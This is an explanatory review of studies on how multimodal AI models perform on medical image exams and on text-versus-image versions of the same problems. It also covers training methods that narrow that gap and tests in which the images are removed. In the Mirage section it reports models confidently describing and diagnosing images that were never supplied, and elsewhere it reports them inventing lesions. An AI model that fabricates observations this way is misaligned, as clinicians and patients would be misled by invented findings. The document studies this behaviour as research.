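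Two radiologists, who rated every answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), found the model's explanations worse when it had the images. One gave a median of 5 without images and 3 with them, and the other gave 4 and 3. With images, the model made basic mistakes, such as calling bright areas dark or putting a lesion on the wrong side of the body. The ratings were not entirely fair, because the raters knew which model had written each answer. They also judged the text-only answers by how reasonable a guess was from the text, and without images the model had no scan to describe incorrectly.

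In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) then tested eight models on 233 questions. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) added three models released in November 2025 and the August 2025 exam, which brought the total to 327 questions.

| Model | Questions | With images | Without images | Difference in points | P |
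|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 233 | 41.6% | 43.8% | −2.1 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4o | 233 | 51.9% | 48.5% | +3.4 | 0.302 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 233 | 54.5% | 56.7% | −2.1 | 0.590 |
| GPT-4.1 | 233 | 60.5% | 55.4% | +5.2 | 0.134 |
| GPT-4.5 | 233 | 66.5% | 59.2% | +7.3 | 0.030 |
| o4-mini | 233 | 70.0% | 64.8% | +5.2 | 0.134 |
| o3 | 233 | 72.1% | 67.0% | +5.2 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 233 | 69.5% | 58.8% | +10.7 | 0.001 |
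| GPT-5.1 | 327 | 74.6% | 71.6% | +3.1 | 0.237 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 327 | 76.8% | 70.3% | +6.4 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 327 | 85.3% | 74.3% | +11.0 | below 0.001 |

The images did not measurably improve the scores of GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, was the first model with a clear gain. The evidence for GPT-4.5's gain (P = 0.030) is weaker than it looks, because Hirano and colleagues ran eight tests. Eight independent tests would produce at least one P below 0.05 by luck about a third of the time.

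Images may have helped OpenAI's o3 even though its scores with and without them did not differ significantly. It got 12 more questions right with images, and a true gain of that size would often fail to reach significance on 233 questions. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini also gained 12. Of the six models in this round that came out in 2025, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve with images. The images probably helped most of the others at least a little.

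Most of the progress on this exam came from models getting better at answering without the images. Between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 3 Pro, the score rose by about 44 points with images and about 30 without them. Better use of the images accounts for only the remaining 13 or so. These figures are approximate because the two models did not answer exactly the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro did better without images (74.3%) than o3 did with them (72.1%).

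Even in the first round, the text-only GPT-4 Turbo recognised several inherited diseases from the patient description and answer options. A high score without images leaves less room for images to help, so it is useful to compare the percentage by which images reduce each model's errors. Gemini 3 Pro missed 84 of the 327 questions without images and 48 with them, a 43% reduction. The reduction was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11% for GPT-5.1.

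Some questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Only members of the radiological society can download the papers, but a member could have posted questions online. Gemini 3 Pro's training data ends in January 2025, so it could not have included the August 2025 exam. On the 94 image questions from that exam, the model scored 88% with images and 77% without, compared with 84% and 73% on the older papers. Since it did no worse on the newer exam, leaks are unlikely to explain much of its score.

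Miki and colleagues also ran the 2025 questions with the wrong images, taken at random from other questions in the same exam. Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell from 83 to 65, fewer than the 72 it got without images. The drop indicates that it was using the images. GPT-5.1 fell from 75 to 69 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 75 to 71. Claude had got 76 right without images, so the gain from images it showed over all 327 questions did not appear in the 2025 exam.

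### Gemini 3 Pro and newly certified radiologists

The pass mark of the Japanese exam is secret. To estimate it, Miki and colleagues asked five radiologists who had passed in August 2025 to reconstruct their answers three months later. The five scored between 65% and 83% on the 94 questions, with a mean of 72%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88%, which is five more correct answers than the best of the radiologists.

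This baseline is weak because five people are too few to represent newly certified radiologists, and when they had forgotten what they answered, they worked the question out again, possibly after learning more in the meantime. Gemini 3 Pro's score also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about two points, and its majority answers over five runs scored 85% rather than 88%. The study is evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would probably have passed the exam, but it is too small to show that the model outperforms newly certified radiologists in general.

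However, passing would not prove that the model can read scans. Without images, the three models from November 2025 scored between 77% and 81% on the 2025 questions, all above the average of the five radiologists who had passed. Human candidates always see the images, so the examiners had no reason to make the questions impossible to answer without them. Miki and colleagues point to image-only tests of similar difficulty, such as RadLE, as a way to measure image reading separately.

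The models' explanations show that a model can answer correctly for the wrong reasons. In one question, scans of a woman who is 13 weeks pregnant show an ovarian cyst with a nodule in its wall that looks like cancer. All four models that Miki and colleagues tested chose the correct answer, a benign cyst caused by endometriosis, while two of the five radiologists got it wrong. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not mention the nodule, and GPT-5.1 put the mass on the wrong side. Only Gemini 3 Pro described the nodule in detail and explained why it was probably harmless.

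Two radiologists rated how well each model had described the images in the 2025 exam. They gave low ratings to 13 of Gemini 3 Pro's 94 answers, 27 of Claude Opus 4.5's and 34 of GPT-5.1's. In seven of Gemini's 13, the main fault was describing a lesion that did not exist. In another question about a lung scan, all four models described an abnormal image of the patient's breathing as normal and reached the wrong diagnosis. Four of the five radiologists also got that question wrong.

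The exam also leaves out a large part of a radiologist's work. Its questions present a few images that the examiners selected. In a hospital, radiologists must find the important abnormality among many normal images, and Miki and colleagues did not test that skill.

### Exams without the picture or without the text

Studies that tested models from the same period as GPT-4o on other exams had similar results to the early Japanese studies. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Surgical Training* reports that images did not improve the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the Japan Surgical Board Examination.

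In Brazil, Requena, Rizzi and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions*, tested ChatGPT 4.0 and DeepSeek on 218 questions from the Progress Test, an exam that medical students in every year take. Each question had one picture, table or graph and four options. The researchers ran it in full, then without the visual, and then without the description of the case. These are the scores over all 218 questions:

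| Version of the question | ChatGPT 4.0 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Full question | 72.9% | 65.1% |
| Without the visual | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| Without the case description | 49.1% | 48.2% |

Both models scored slightly higher without the visual, though the differences were not significant. The visuals included about as many tables and graphs as medical scans (27% each), so the lack of benefit was not limited to scans. Without the case description, both models still scored far above the 25% expected by chance. This does not prove that they read the visuals, because they still had the answer options, which could have helped them choose correctly on some questions.

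GPT-4o did benefit from images in another study, which compared it with physicians on two sets of diagnostic questions. According to *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis*, the scores were:

| Question set | Who answered | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | GPT-4o | 75% | 89% |
| Main set | Physicians | 42% | 71% |
| NEJM set | GPT-4o | 50% | 70% |
| NEJM set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 35% |
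| NEJM set | Physicians | 37% | 72% |

Adding the images raised the physicians' score on the main set by 28 points and GPT-4o's by 14. GPT-4o still led on that set because it scored much higher on text alone. The physicians also gained more from the images on the NEJM set, enough to draw level with GPT-4o.

The type of image may partly explain the conflicting results. Hirano and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 improved from 83.6% to 90.7% on US medical licensing questions when it was given the images. Most of those images were photographs, microscope slides, heart traces and diagrams rather than radiology scans. The questions were also in English, unlike those in the Japanese exam, and Hirano and colleagues did not test how much this mattered.

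Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026) tested image reading another way in *Performance of multimodal large language models*. They removed all non-essential clinical context from 208 image questions in practice exams for first- and second-year medical students at an Australian university. Nearly half of the images were microscope slides of tissue, and the rest were scans and pictures from surgery. The researchers asked each question three times and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time. ChatGPT-5.1 scored 75.5%, Gemini 2.5 59.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.8% and Grok 4 34.6%.

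These scores are 41 points apart, while the five models that Huang and colleagues tested were 17 points apart on the image questions of the American exam. Text that all models can use may have hidden differences in how well they read images. The scoring rule also contributed to the wider spread, since it penalises inconsistent answers. The ranking is weak evidence about the companies' best models, because Lu and colleagues used the "Fast" version of Gemini 2.5. More than half of the questions required a short written answer. ChatGPT-5.1 got 67.8% of those right, compared with 84.9% of the multiple-choice questions, so it would have scored higher on a test with only multiple-choice questions.

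ChatGPT-5.1's score shows that the model can read many medical images, even though GPT-5.1 gained only three points from images on the Japanese exam. Specialist scans may have been too hard for it, while slides and scans for beginners were not. Alternatively, the text of the Japanese questions may have been enough for it to reach the same answers without the images. The difference matters to a radiologist who wants to use the model, but the two studies differ in both their images and their amount of text, so they cannot separate these explanations.

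### How an overall mark can hide weak image reading

Most professional exams have a much smaller share of image questions than radiology exams do. Suppose that 90% of the questions on a paper are text and 10% have images, and that a model gets 95% of the text questions and 65% of the image questions right. Its overall mark is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92%.

On a 200-question exam, the model would miss 9 of the 180 text questions and 7 of the 20 image questions. It would score 92% overall, despite missing about one image question in three. If it guessed at random among four options on every image question, it would still score about 88%. On the Chinese nursing exam, where six of the 240 questions have images, a model could get all six wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points.

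In 2026, Spain's MIR, the exam that decides which doctors get specialist training posts, had 200 valid questions, 24 of them with images. GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, answered 199 correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 198. Because GPT-5.2 made only one error, it must have got at least 23 of the 24 image questions right, so its overall mark does not conceal the kind of weakness in the example above.

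Twenty-four questions are a small sample. If the one error was on an image question, the true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. GPT-5.2 did much worse on the radiology questions of Liu and colleagues, where it got 71.7% of the image questions right. The difference may come partly from that test's use of the model's automatic mode rather than high effort, and partly from harder images.

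Some of the MIR's image questions may also have been easy to answer without the image. The first question in the Ministerio de Sanidad's *Formulario preguntas de examen del año 2025-26* describes a 17-year-old with three months of knee pain who once had a minor injury there. Candidates see a radiograph and choose among osteosarcoma, a bone infection, a joint disorder and another type of tumour. The correct answer is osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that typically appears near the knee in teenagers, so a model could choose it from the patient's age and the site of the pain.

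## The same problem given as text and as an image

Text and image questions in real exams also differ in subject and skill, so their scores cannot show how much accuracy a model loses because of the pictures. A cleaner test is to give a model the same problem once as text and once as an image. The drop in accuracy from text to image is the modality gap. Both versions need the same knowledge and have the same answer, so if the image contains everything in the text, only the medium can explain a difference.

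Two benchmarks from 2024 are early examples of this design. IsoBench contains the same maths, science and chess problems in text and in pictures, while MathVerse gradually moves information from the text of geometry problems into the diagram. Three studies from 2026 applied the design to newer models. One replaced individual words with pictures, and the other two printed whole questions as images.

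### Words replaced with pictures

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name. In one question, pictures replaced "cards", "aces" and "gas tank". Of the 42 models tested, 11 answered that question correctly as text but incorrectly with the pictures.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, chose words and phrases that could be shown as pictures, and Gemini then generated the pictures. Hua and colleagues kept a picture only if Gemini 2.0 Flash judged that it preserved the sentence's meaning. They kept a question only if the same model answered it correctly as text, failed when the chosen words were removed, and succeeded when written captions replaced the pictures. These checks left 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures, about 4.6 per question.

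All 42 models did worse with the pictures. The average gap was 19.6 points, with a range from 4.2 to 47.4. These are the scores of some of the models:

| Model | Text | With pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 92.6% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 91.4% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2% | 88.7% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 92.8% | 80.8% | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.2% | 57.1% | 21.1 |
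| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 69.3% | 22.0 |

Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average, and other models lost 25.5. Reasoning models also tend to be newer and stronger, so a fairer comparison is between the two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The reasoning version lost a little over half as many points as the other version.

Asking a non-reasoning model to reason did not have the same effect. Hua and colleagues tried step-by-step prompts, worked examples and both together on three such models. Scores rose on both text and images, but the gap between them did not reliably shrink. The step-by-step prompt widened it by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by a similar amount for the 8B version. Among open non-reasoning models, ten times as much training compute was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller, and the relationship was weak.

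The gap was 13.5 points on questions with one picture and about 20 on questions with more, averaged over nine models. Pictures make the input much longer, and the length alone might confuse a model. To check this, the researchers restored the original words and added blank white images of the same size. Each model's overall score stayed within one point of its text score, and the average loss was no more than 1.5 points however many blank images there were.

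A second control replaced each word with an image of the printed word. Seven of the nine models lost between 0.4 and 7.0 points with printed words, a small part of what they lost with pictures. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 98.0% on text, 97.6% with printed words and 90.3% with pictures. Most of its difficulty therefore lay in matching a picture to the right concept. The other two models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-1B, were among the weakest and lost nearly as much with printed words as with pictures.

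Some of the pictures were unclear to people too. Two people tried to pick the intended word for each of 213 pictures from four options, and they were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. If each picture has an 8% to 11% chance of misleading a person, between a third and two fifths of the questions would contain at least one misleading picture. The rest of the sentence would often make the meaning clear, so people would lose far fewer points than that. But nobody gave people the whole test, and unclear pictures could account for much of the loss in models with a gap of 6 to 9 points.

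The record low gap of 4.2 points also calls for caution, because it comes from Gemini 3 Flash, whose text score of 92.5% was oddly low for a strong model. When Hua and colleagues rebuilt the test with GPT-5-mini as the filter, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.3% on text and its gap was 7.7 points, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 8.1.

### Whole questions printed as images

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) printed entire questions in black on a white image. They tested GPT-5.2 and six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. In one condition, the model first transcribed the image and then answered the question from its own transcription, given as ordinary text. This separates reading the question from answering it.

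The largest gaps appeared on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren:

| Model | Text | Image | Own transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower when the question was given as an image, yet it solved almost every question from its own transcription. It could read the question and do the maths, but it usually failed when it had to do both in one step. Three of the five models had no gap between the two formats. The remaining two, Pixtral-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored below 25% in both formats, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of images. GPT-5.2's low score on its own transcriptions is hard to reconcile with its 96.5% when given the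 image, and may be due to a fault in the two-step procedure.

Gaps on tests of knowledge were mostly smaller. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 78.4% to 71.0% on MMLU, and GPT-5.2 from 92.3% to 90.9%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to how much the models wrote. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 618 characters when the question was text and 32 when it was an image. The answer markers required by the prompt would take up more than half of those 32 characters, leaving no room for intermediate steps. Pixtral's answers shrank from 115 characters to 23.

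The types of error fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues sorted 4,195 wrong answers into categories, with GPT-5.2 proposing the labels and people reviewing them. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on text and 16.7% on images, while the shares for faulty knowledge and faulty reasoning hardly changed. They conclude that images don't impair the models' knowledge or logic. The shares alone can't prove this, because a constant share of a larger total means more errors of that type.

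The prompt may also have encouraged short answers, because it told the models to put "only the final answer" between the markers, which a model could take as an instruction to write nothing else. Such details had a large effect on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which scored 94.9% on GSM8K when the image contained both the question and the instruction, but 4.5% when the instruction came separately as text. The model could clearly solve the problems from an image, so the drop must have come from how it responded to the instruction.

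Scores also depended on how the text looked. Some models scored up to 47 points lower on images of text in a handwriting font than on text input. Most models still did reasonably well with images at half the original resolution, but much worse below that.

On real documents the gap sometimes reversed. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 51.9% of questions about scientific papers when given the extracted text and 77.3% when given images of the pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models saw many such pages in training. However, the two versions also differ in content. The page images include layout, tables and figures that the extracted text lacks, although the researchers removed questions that depended on tables or figures. Their second set of real documents, screenshots of Wikipedia, has a similar problem, since the screenshot and text version in their printed example are worded differently.

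### Separating reading from reasoning

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, used the same three conditions on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. They split the modality gap into two parts:

text score − image score = (text score − transcription score) + (transcription score − image score).

The first part is the accuracy the model loses by misreading the image, and the second is the accuracy it loses by reasoning from the image instead of from its own transcription.

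| Model | Text | Own transcription | Image | Problems transcribed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 96.7% |

These models scored 7.2 points lower on average when the problem was given as an image. They did slightly better with their own transcriptions than with the original text, so misreading explains none of the average loss. Lau and colleagues call the loss not caused by misreading a "reasoning-access gap", meaning that the model can solve the problem but does not use that ability when the problem comes as an image.

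In one of their examples, the task is to find the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). InternVL3.5-1B copied the point correctly from the image and placed it on the positive vertical axis. It then gave the angle as 0, but it gave the correct angle, π/2, when the same problem was given as text.

Lau and colleagues also report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on images came on problems it had transcribed correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and would have got about 122 of the 500 wrong even as text, compared with 144 as images. Most of the 92% are therefore problems that were too hard for it in either form. The comparison with its own transcriptions is better evidence, but the model transcribed each problem in a separate run, and it may have read some symbols less accurately when it also had to solve the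 problem.

Shorter answers cannot explain this gap. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 949 tokens (pieces of text of roughly a word or less) for text and 985 for images, and the other three models also wrote about as much in both conditions. Sun and colleagues found a nineteenfold difference in length for the same model. The prompt is the most likely reason the two studies differ, since Lau and colleagues explicitly told the models to reason step by step. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 5 points on competition maths with that prompt, but 63 on much easier problems with the prompt Sun and colleagues used. It probably lost most of the 63 points because it skipped working, which a better prompt can restore, but the remaining few points need another explanation.

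Some newer models have the gap as well. Lau and colleagues tested three of them on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions:

| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA, text | GPQA, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |

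The gap averaged 7.5 points on the harder test and 2.5 on MATH-500, where scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for a gap. The researchers capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model on graduate-level science, so a higher cap might have changed both sets of scores. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lost only about one point on GPQA questions.

### Where the loss could occur

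An image goes through several steps before a model can answer a question about it, and accuracy could suffer at any of them.

The first is the division of the image into patches, which the model then often compresses. In Gemma 3, one vector represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. In small print, that square can hold several symbols, and a minus sign takes up only a few of its pixels. The sharp fall in accuracy at low resolution is direct evidence that models lose detail this way, but the high transcription scores suggest that clean print at a normal size mostly survives. The loss also depends on the layout. When Lau and colleagues forced the printed problems into a square, the share that Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed correctly fell from 96.7% to 92.5%.

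An overall transcription score can hide the errors that lead to wrong answers. For example, a model that copies 99 words correctly but misses a minus sign will score almost perfectly on transcription and can still get the answer wrong. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between how accurately models transcribed text and how well they answered from the image.

A second possible cause is an encoder that produces similar vectors for images that look different to people. The language model then has little information to tell them apart, however well it reasons. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong and colleagues, 2024) found such pairs of photographs for CLIP, a widely used encoder. The three studies from 2026 did not compare encoder vectors in this way. In the tests with word pictures, most models lost far more on pictures of things than on printed words. This is compatible with an encoder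 problem, but the pictures may also have been ambiguous.

The third explanation is that the vectors contain the necessary information but do not trigger the reasoning that the language model learned from text. The transcription results support this, because the same model recovers the lost accuracy once it has turned the image into words. Lau and colleagues also tested this explanation by training Qwen3-VL-8B to reason better from images, using a method described below, and then inserting the trained model's image vectors into the untrained one. The untrained model's score on printed problems rose from 70.9% to 75.2%, about the same as its text score. Nothing else in the untrained model had changed, so it must already have been able to solve the extra problems.

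Lau and colleagues made a related but less direct measurement. They compared the model's internal states on text prompts with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, and used the difference to define a set of directions associated with reasoning. They then measured how much of the model's response to an image lay along those directions. The share rose from 0.315 to 0.377 after training, and it tended to be higher on questions that models answered correctly. That correlation might arise because easier questions produce both a higher share and more correct answers.

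The fourth possible cause is the training data. A model is trained to predict the next piece of text, so if the words of a training question are enough to predict the answer, training does little to teach the model to use the image. Hua and colleagues found partial support for this when they gave Qwen2-VL-7B extra training on text alone, and its gap grew from 23.2 to 26.8 points. This shows that more training on text can make a model favour text, but the extra training contained no images, so it did not test the effect of training with images that the model could ignore. This cause also cannot directly affect a question printed entirely as an image, because there is no separate text to rely on. It could only have left the model with weaker image skills beforehand.

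### Training a model on its own text answers

A model that can already solve a problem as text can be trained on its own solution to solve the image version, a method called self-distillation. Sun and colleagues collected each model's correct answers to text questions, including the working, and trained the model to produce the same answers from images of the printed questions. They left the vision encoder unchanged and adjusted a small set of weights added to the language model. One run used about 7,000 examples and took two or three hours on a single processor.

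| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Image score before | Image score after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | GSM8K | 30.7% | 92.7% | 62.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMLU | MMLU | 71.0% | 71.7% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | GSM8K | MMLU | 33.9% | 68.0% | 25.9 | 7.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | MMLU | MMLU | 33.9% | 72.5% | 25.9 | 1.5 |

The result on GSM8K is impressive, but a smaller gap between text and image scores does not always mean better use of images. After Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on MMLU, its image score on that test rose by less than a point while the gap shrank by 7. The gap therefore shrank mainly because the model got worse at text, where its score must have fallen by at least 6 points.

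Training the vision encoder instead of the language model also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's image score on GSM8K, to 85.3%, though this was a smaller gain. It seems that training either part can improve how the model reasons from images. Keeping wrong answers in the training set made little difference, which suggests that the model mostly learned to write out its working.

Lau and colleagues tried a version of self-distillation as well, and compared it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each problem and training favours the ones that turn out to be correct. They trained each model on problems it had solved as text but failed as images. Their method, called TIGER, uses reinforcement learning on the printed images. As a control, they ran the same training with the problems as text. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on image questions:

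| Test | Before training | Self-distillation | Reinforcement on text | Reinforcement on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, printed | 70.9% | 77.1% | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| MathVerse (maths with diagrams) | 54.5% | 60.8% | 57.5% | 65.8% |
| MathVision (maths with pictures) | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| EMMA (science, maths and coding) | 30.6% | 24.1% | 34.8% | 36.3% |

Self-distillation raised scores on printed problems and MathVerse but lowered them on the other two tests. Copying a solution written for text may not suit a question where the model has to keep consulting a picture. Reinforcement learning on images improved all four scores. On printed problems, though, training on text produced most of the same gain, so much of it came from practice at maths. MathVerse is better evidence that training on images helps, since training on text added 3 points there and training on images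 added 11.

The gains on broader tests were smaller. TIGER raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MMMU from 64.9% to 69.0% and on ChartQAPro, a chart-reading test, from 41.4% to 42.3%. Lau and colleagues give no scores on these tests for the control trained on text, so some of the MMMU gain may again come from better general reasoning. Sun and colleagues describe scores on MMMU-Pro as largely stable after self-distillation.

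Hua and colleagues instead trained on about 117,000 text instructions in which they had replaced some of the words with generated images, keeping the answers the same. Qwen2-VL-7B still had a gap of 16.7 points on their benchmark after this training, compared with 26.8 after the same training without images.

### From printed text to X-rays

Comparing a model's scores on text and image versions of a problem works for printed text, because turning print into words takes no expertise. An X-ray, however, has no text version with the same content. A radiologist's report describes what the doctor saw, so a model given the report can skip the hardest step. If it does better than a model given the X-ray, the difference includes the whole skill of reading an X-ray.

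The evidence also suggests that the size of a model's modality gap depends on the test. Hua and colleagues compared their results with those from SEAM, a 2025 benchmark that presents chess, chemistry, music and graph problems in both text and image form. The eight models that appear in both tended to score well on one test if they scored well on the other, but the sizes of their gaps were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). With only eight models, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a small gap on printed text does not guarantee a small gap on scans.

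Training on images of text similarly failed to help with pictures of things. When Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on images of single words, it read words better, but it scored 43.9% on questions with pictures of things, compared with 44.7% without the training. Training on pictures of things raised that score to 51.3%. A method that improves results on printed text may therefore do little for radiology images.

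Loss of detail is the cause most likely to carry over, because it depends on size rather than subject. If a model with Gemma 3's encoder shrinks a chest X-ray 40 cm wide to 896 pixels across, each pixel covers about 0.45 mm, and each of the 256 vectors covers a square 2.5 cm wide. The edge of a small collapsed lung can be a faint line one or two pixels wide. A reader can often guess a blurred letter from the rest of the word, but it may not be possible to infer a blurred line from the rest of the X-ray. Other models divide images differently, so this calculation does not apply to all of them, and none of the three studies measured the loss on medical images.

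Encoders that blur differences could do similar damage, since a healthy scan and a diseased one may differ only in one small area. So could training data in which the text predicts the answer. Both explanations are plausible, but these studies don't prove either. Radiology questions that give the patient's age and symptoms are an obvious place for text to predict the answer, as the Japanese board exam suggests, but exam scores cannot show what a model learned to ignore in training.

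Models could fail to apply reasoning learned from text to any image, including a scan. But restoring that reasoning helps only if the relevant detail has reached the language model. A longer chain of thought can correct a miscalculated angle in a problem that the model has read correctly, but it cannot recover a nodule that the encoder lost. The models that Liu and colleagues tested had more trouble finding the abnormality than naming the type of scan, which suggests that recognition is a large part of the problem in radiology.

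None of the three studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4. The newest model in any of them is Gemini 3.6 Flash, a smaller and faster type of model from July 2026. Among the larger models, GPT-5.2's scores on text and on images of printed text differed by at most about 2 points on questions from MMLU, GPQA, GSM8K and ARC, a set of school science questions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 lost 6 to 9 points when pictures replaced words. Clean printed text was already a minor obstacle for leading models by early 2026. Their remaining loss on pictures is uncertain because people could not identify all of the pictures either.

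## Scores when the image is taken away, and errors in the answer keys

Other groups have applied the Tokyo radiologists' method of rerunning each question without its image to the benchmarks that developers quote. Any correct answer must then come from the text, general knowledge or luck. Scores can also understate a model's ability, because of errors in the answer key.

### The Mirage study

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three were general: MMMU-Pro and two sets of questions about videos, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. Three were medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (specialist medical questions). The prompts were the same in both runs, so they still told the models to use an image that had been removed.

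For each model and benchmark, the team divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

A second test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about images that were never supplied, ten in each of 20 categories. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time, which the researchers call a mirage. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading "BYR 3342" and exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked about the same missing microscope slide. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the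 time.

The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It named a disease more often than it called the result normal or gave no diagnosis, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its common answers. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so the test imitates an upload that failed without warning. Diagnosing a missing image is dangerous in a hospital, but Phantom-0 only measures whether a model notices that an image is missing, so a model could fail it completely and still read images well when it has them.

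### Telling the model to guess

With the images removed, GPT-5.1 scored lower on MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it gave no such warning. On MMMU-Pro, the model scored higher without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. If the warning made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about once in a thousand times.

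Asadi and colleagues think the model works in two modes and picks up on hidden patterns in a benchmark only when it behaves as if it had the image. They also found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about the benchmark in training. But the warning could have a simpler effect, such as making the model put less work into its answer. The comparison covers only one model and does not establish the cause.

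The result still matters for earlier studies that told the models there were no images. The Tokyo radiologists did this, so the models' scores without images may be too low, and the study may have overestimated how much the images helped.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and scored more than 10 points above the radiologists' average. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-3B about nine months before ReXVQA came out, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

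The comparison with radiologists is not entirely fair, because the model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test and the radiologists had no such practice. The model could learn which answers tend to go with which wording. If 70% of the questions about the site of a fluid build-up had "right side" as their answer, for example, it could score 70% on them by always choosing that answer. The experiment still shows that a model can predict ReXVQA's answers from the text alone well enough to beat radiologists, which is a serious flaw in a test of X-ray reading. It does not measure how much general models rely on the same patterns, since most of their training is on other material.

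### Correcting the ratio for chance

The ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with images can be high even if a model gets nothing from the text. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them. On four-option questions it will get 25% right without images, for a ratio of 0.25 / 0.80 = 0.31. On yes/no questions it will get 50% right, for a ratio of 0.63. The VQA-RAD questions in the study are all yes/no, so a high ratio there is weak evidence that a model can answer from the text alone.

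A fairer version subtracts the chance level *c* from the accuracy without images, *a*₀, and the accuracy with them, *a*₁:

corrected ratio = (a₀ − c) / (a₁ − c).

The measure is 0 when a model scores no better than chance without the images, and 1 when removing them makes no difference. Asadi and colleagues give the figures needed to calculate it for three models on three benchmarks. Chance is about 25% on MMMU-Pro with four options and 20% on the other two benchmarks, which have five.

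| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
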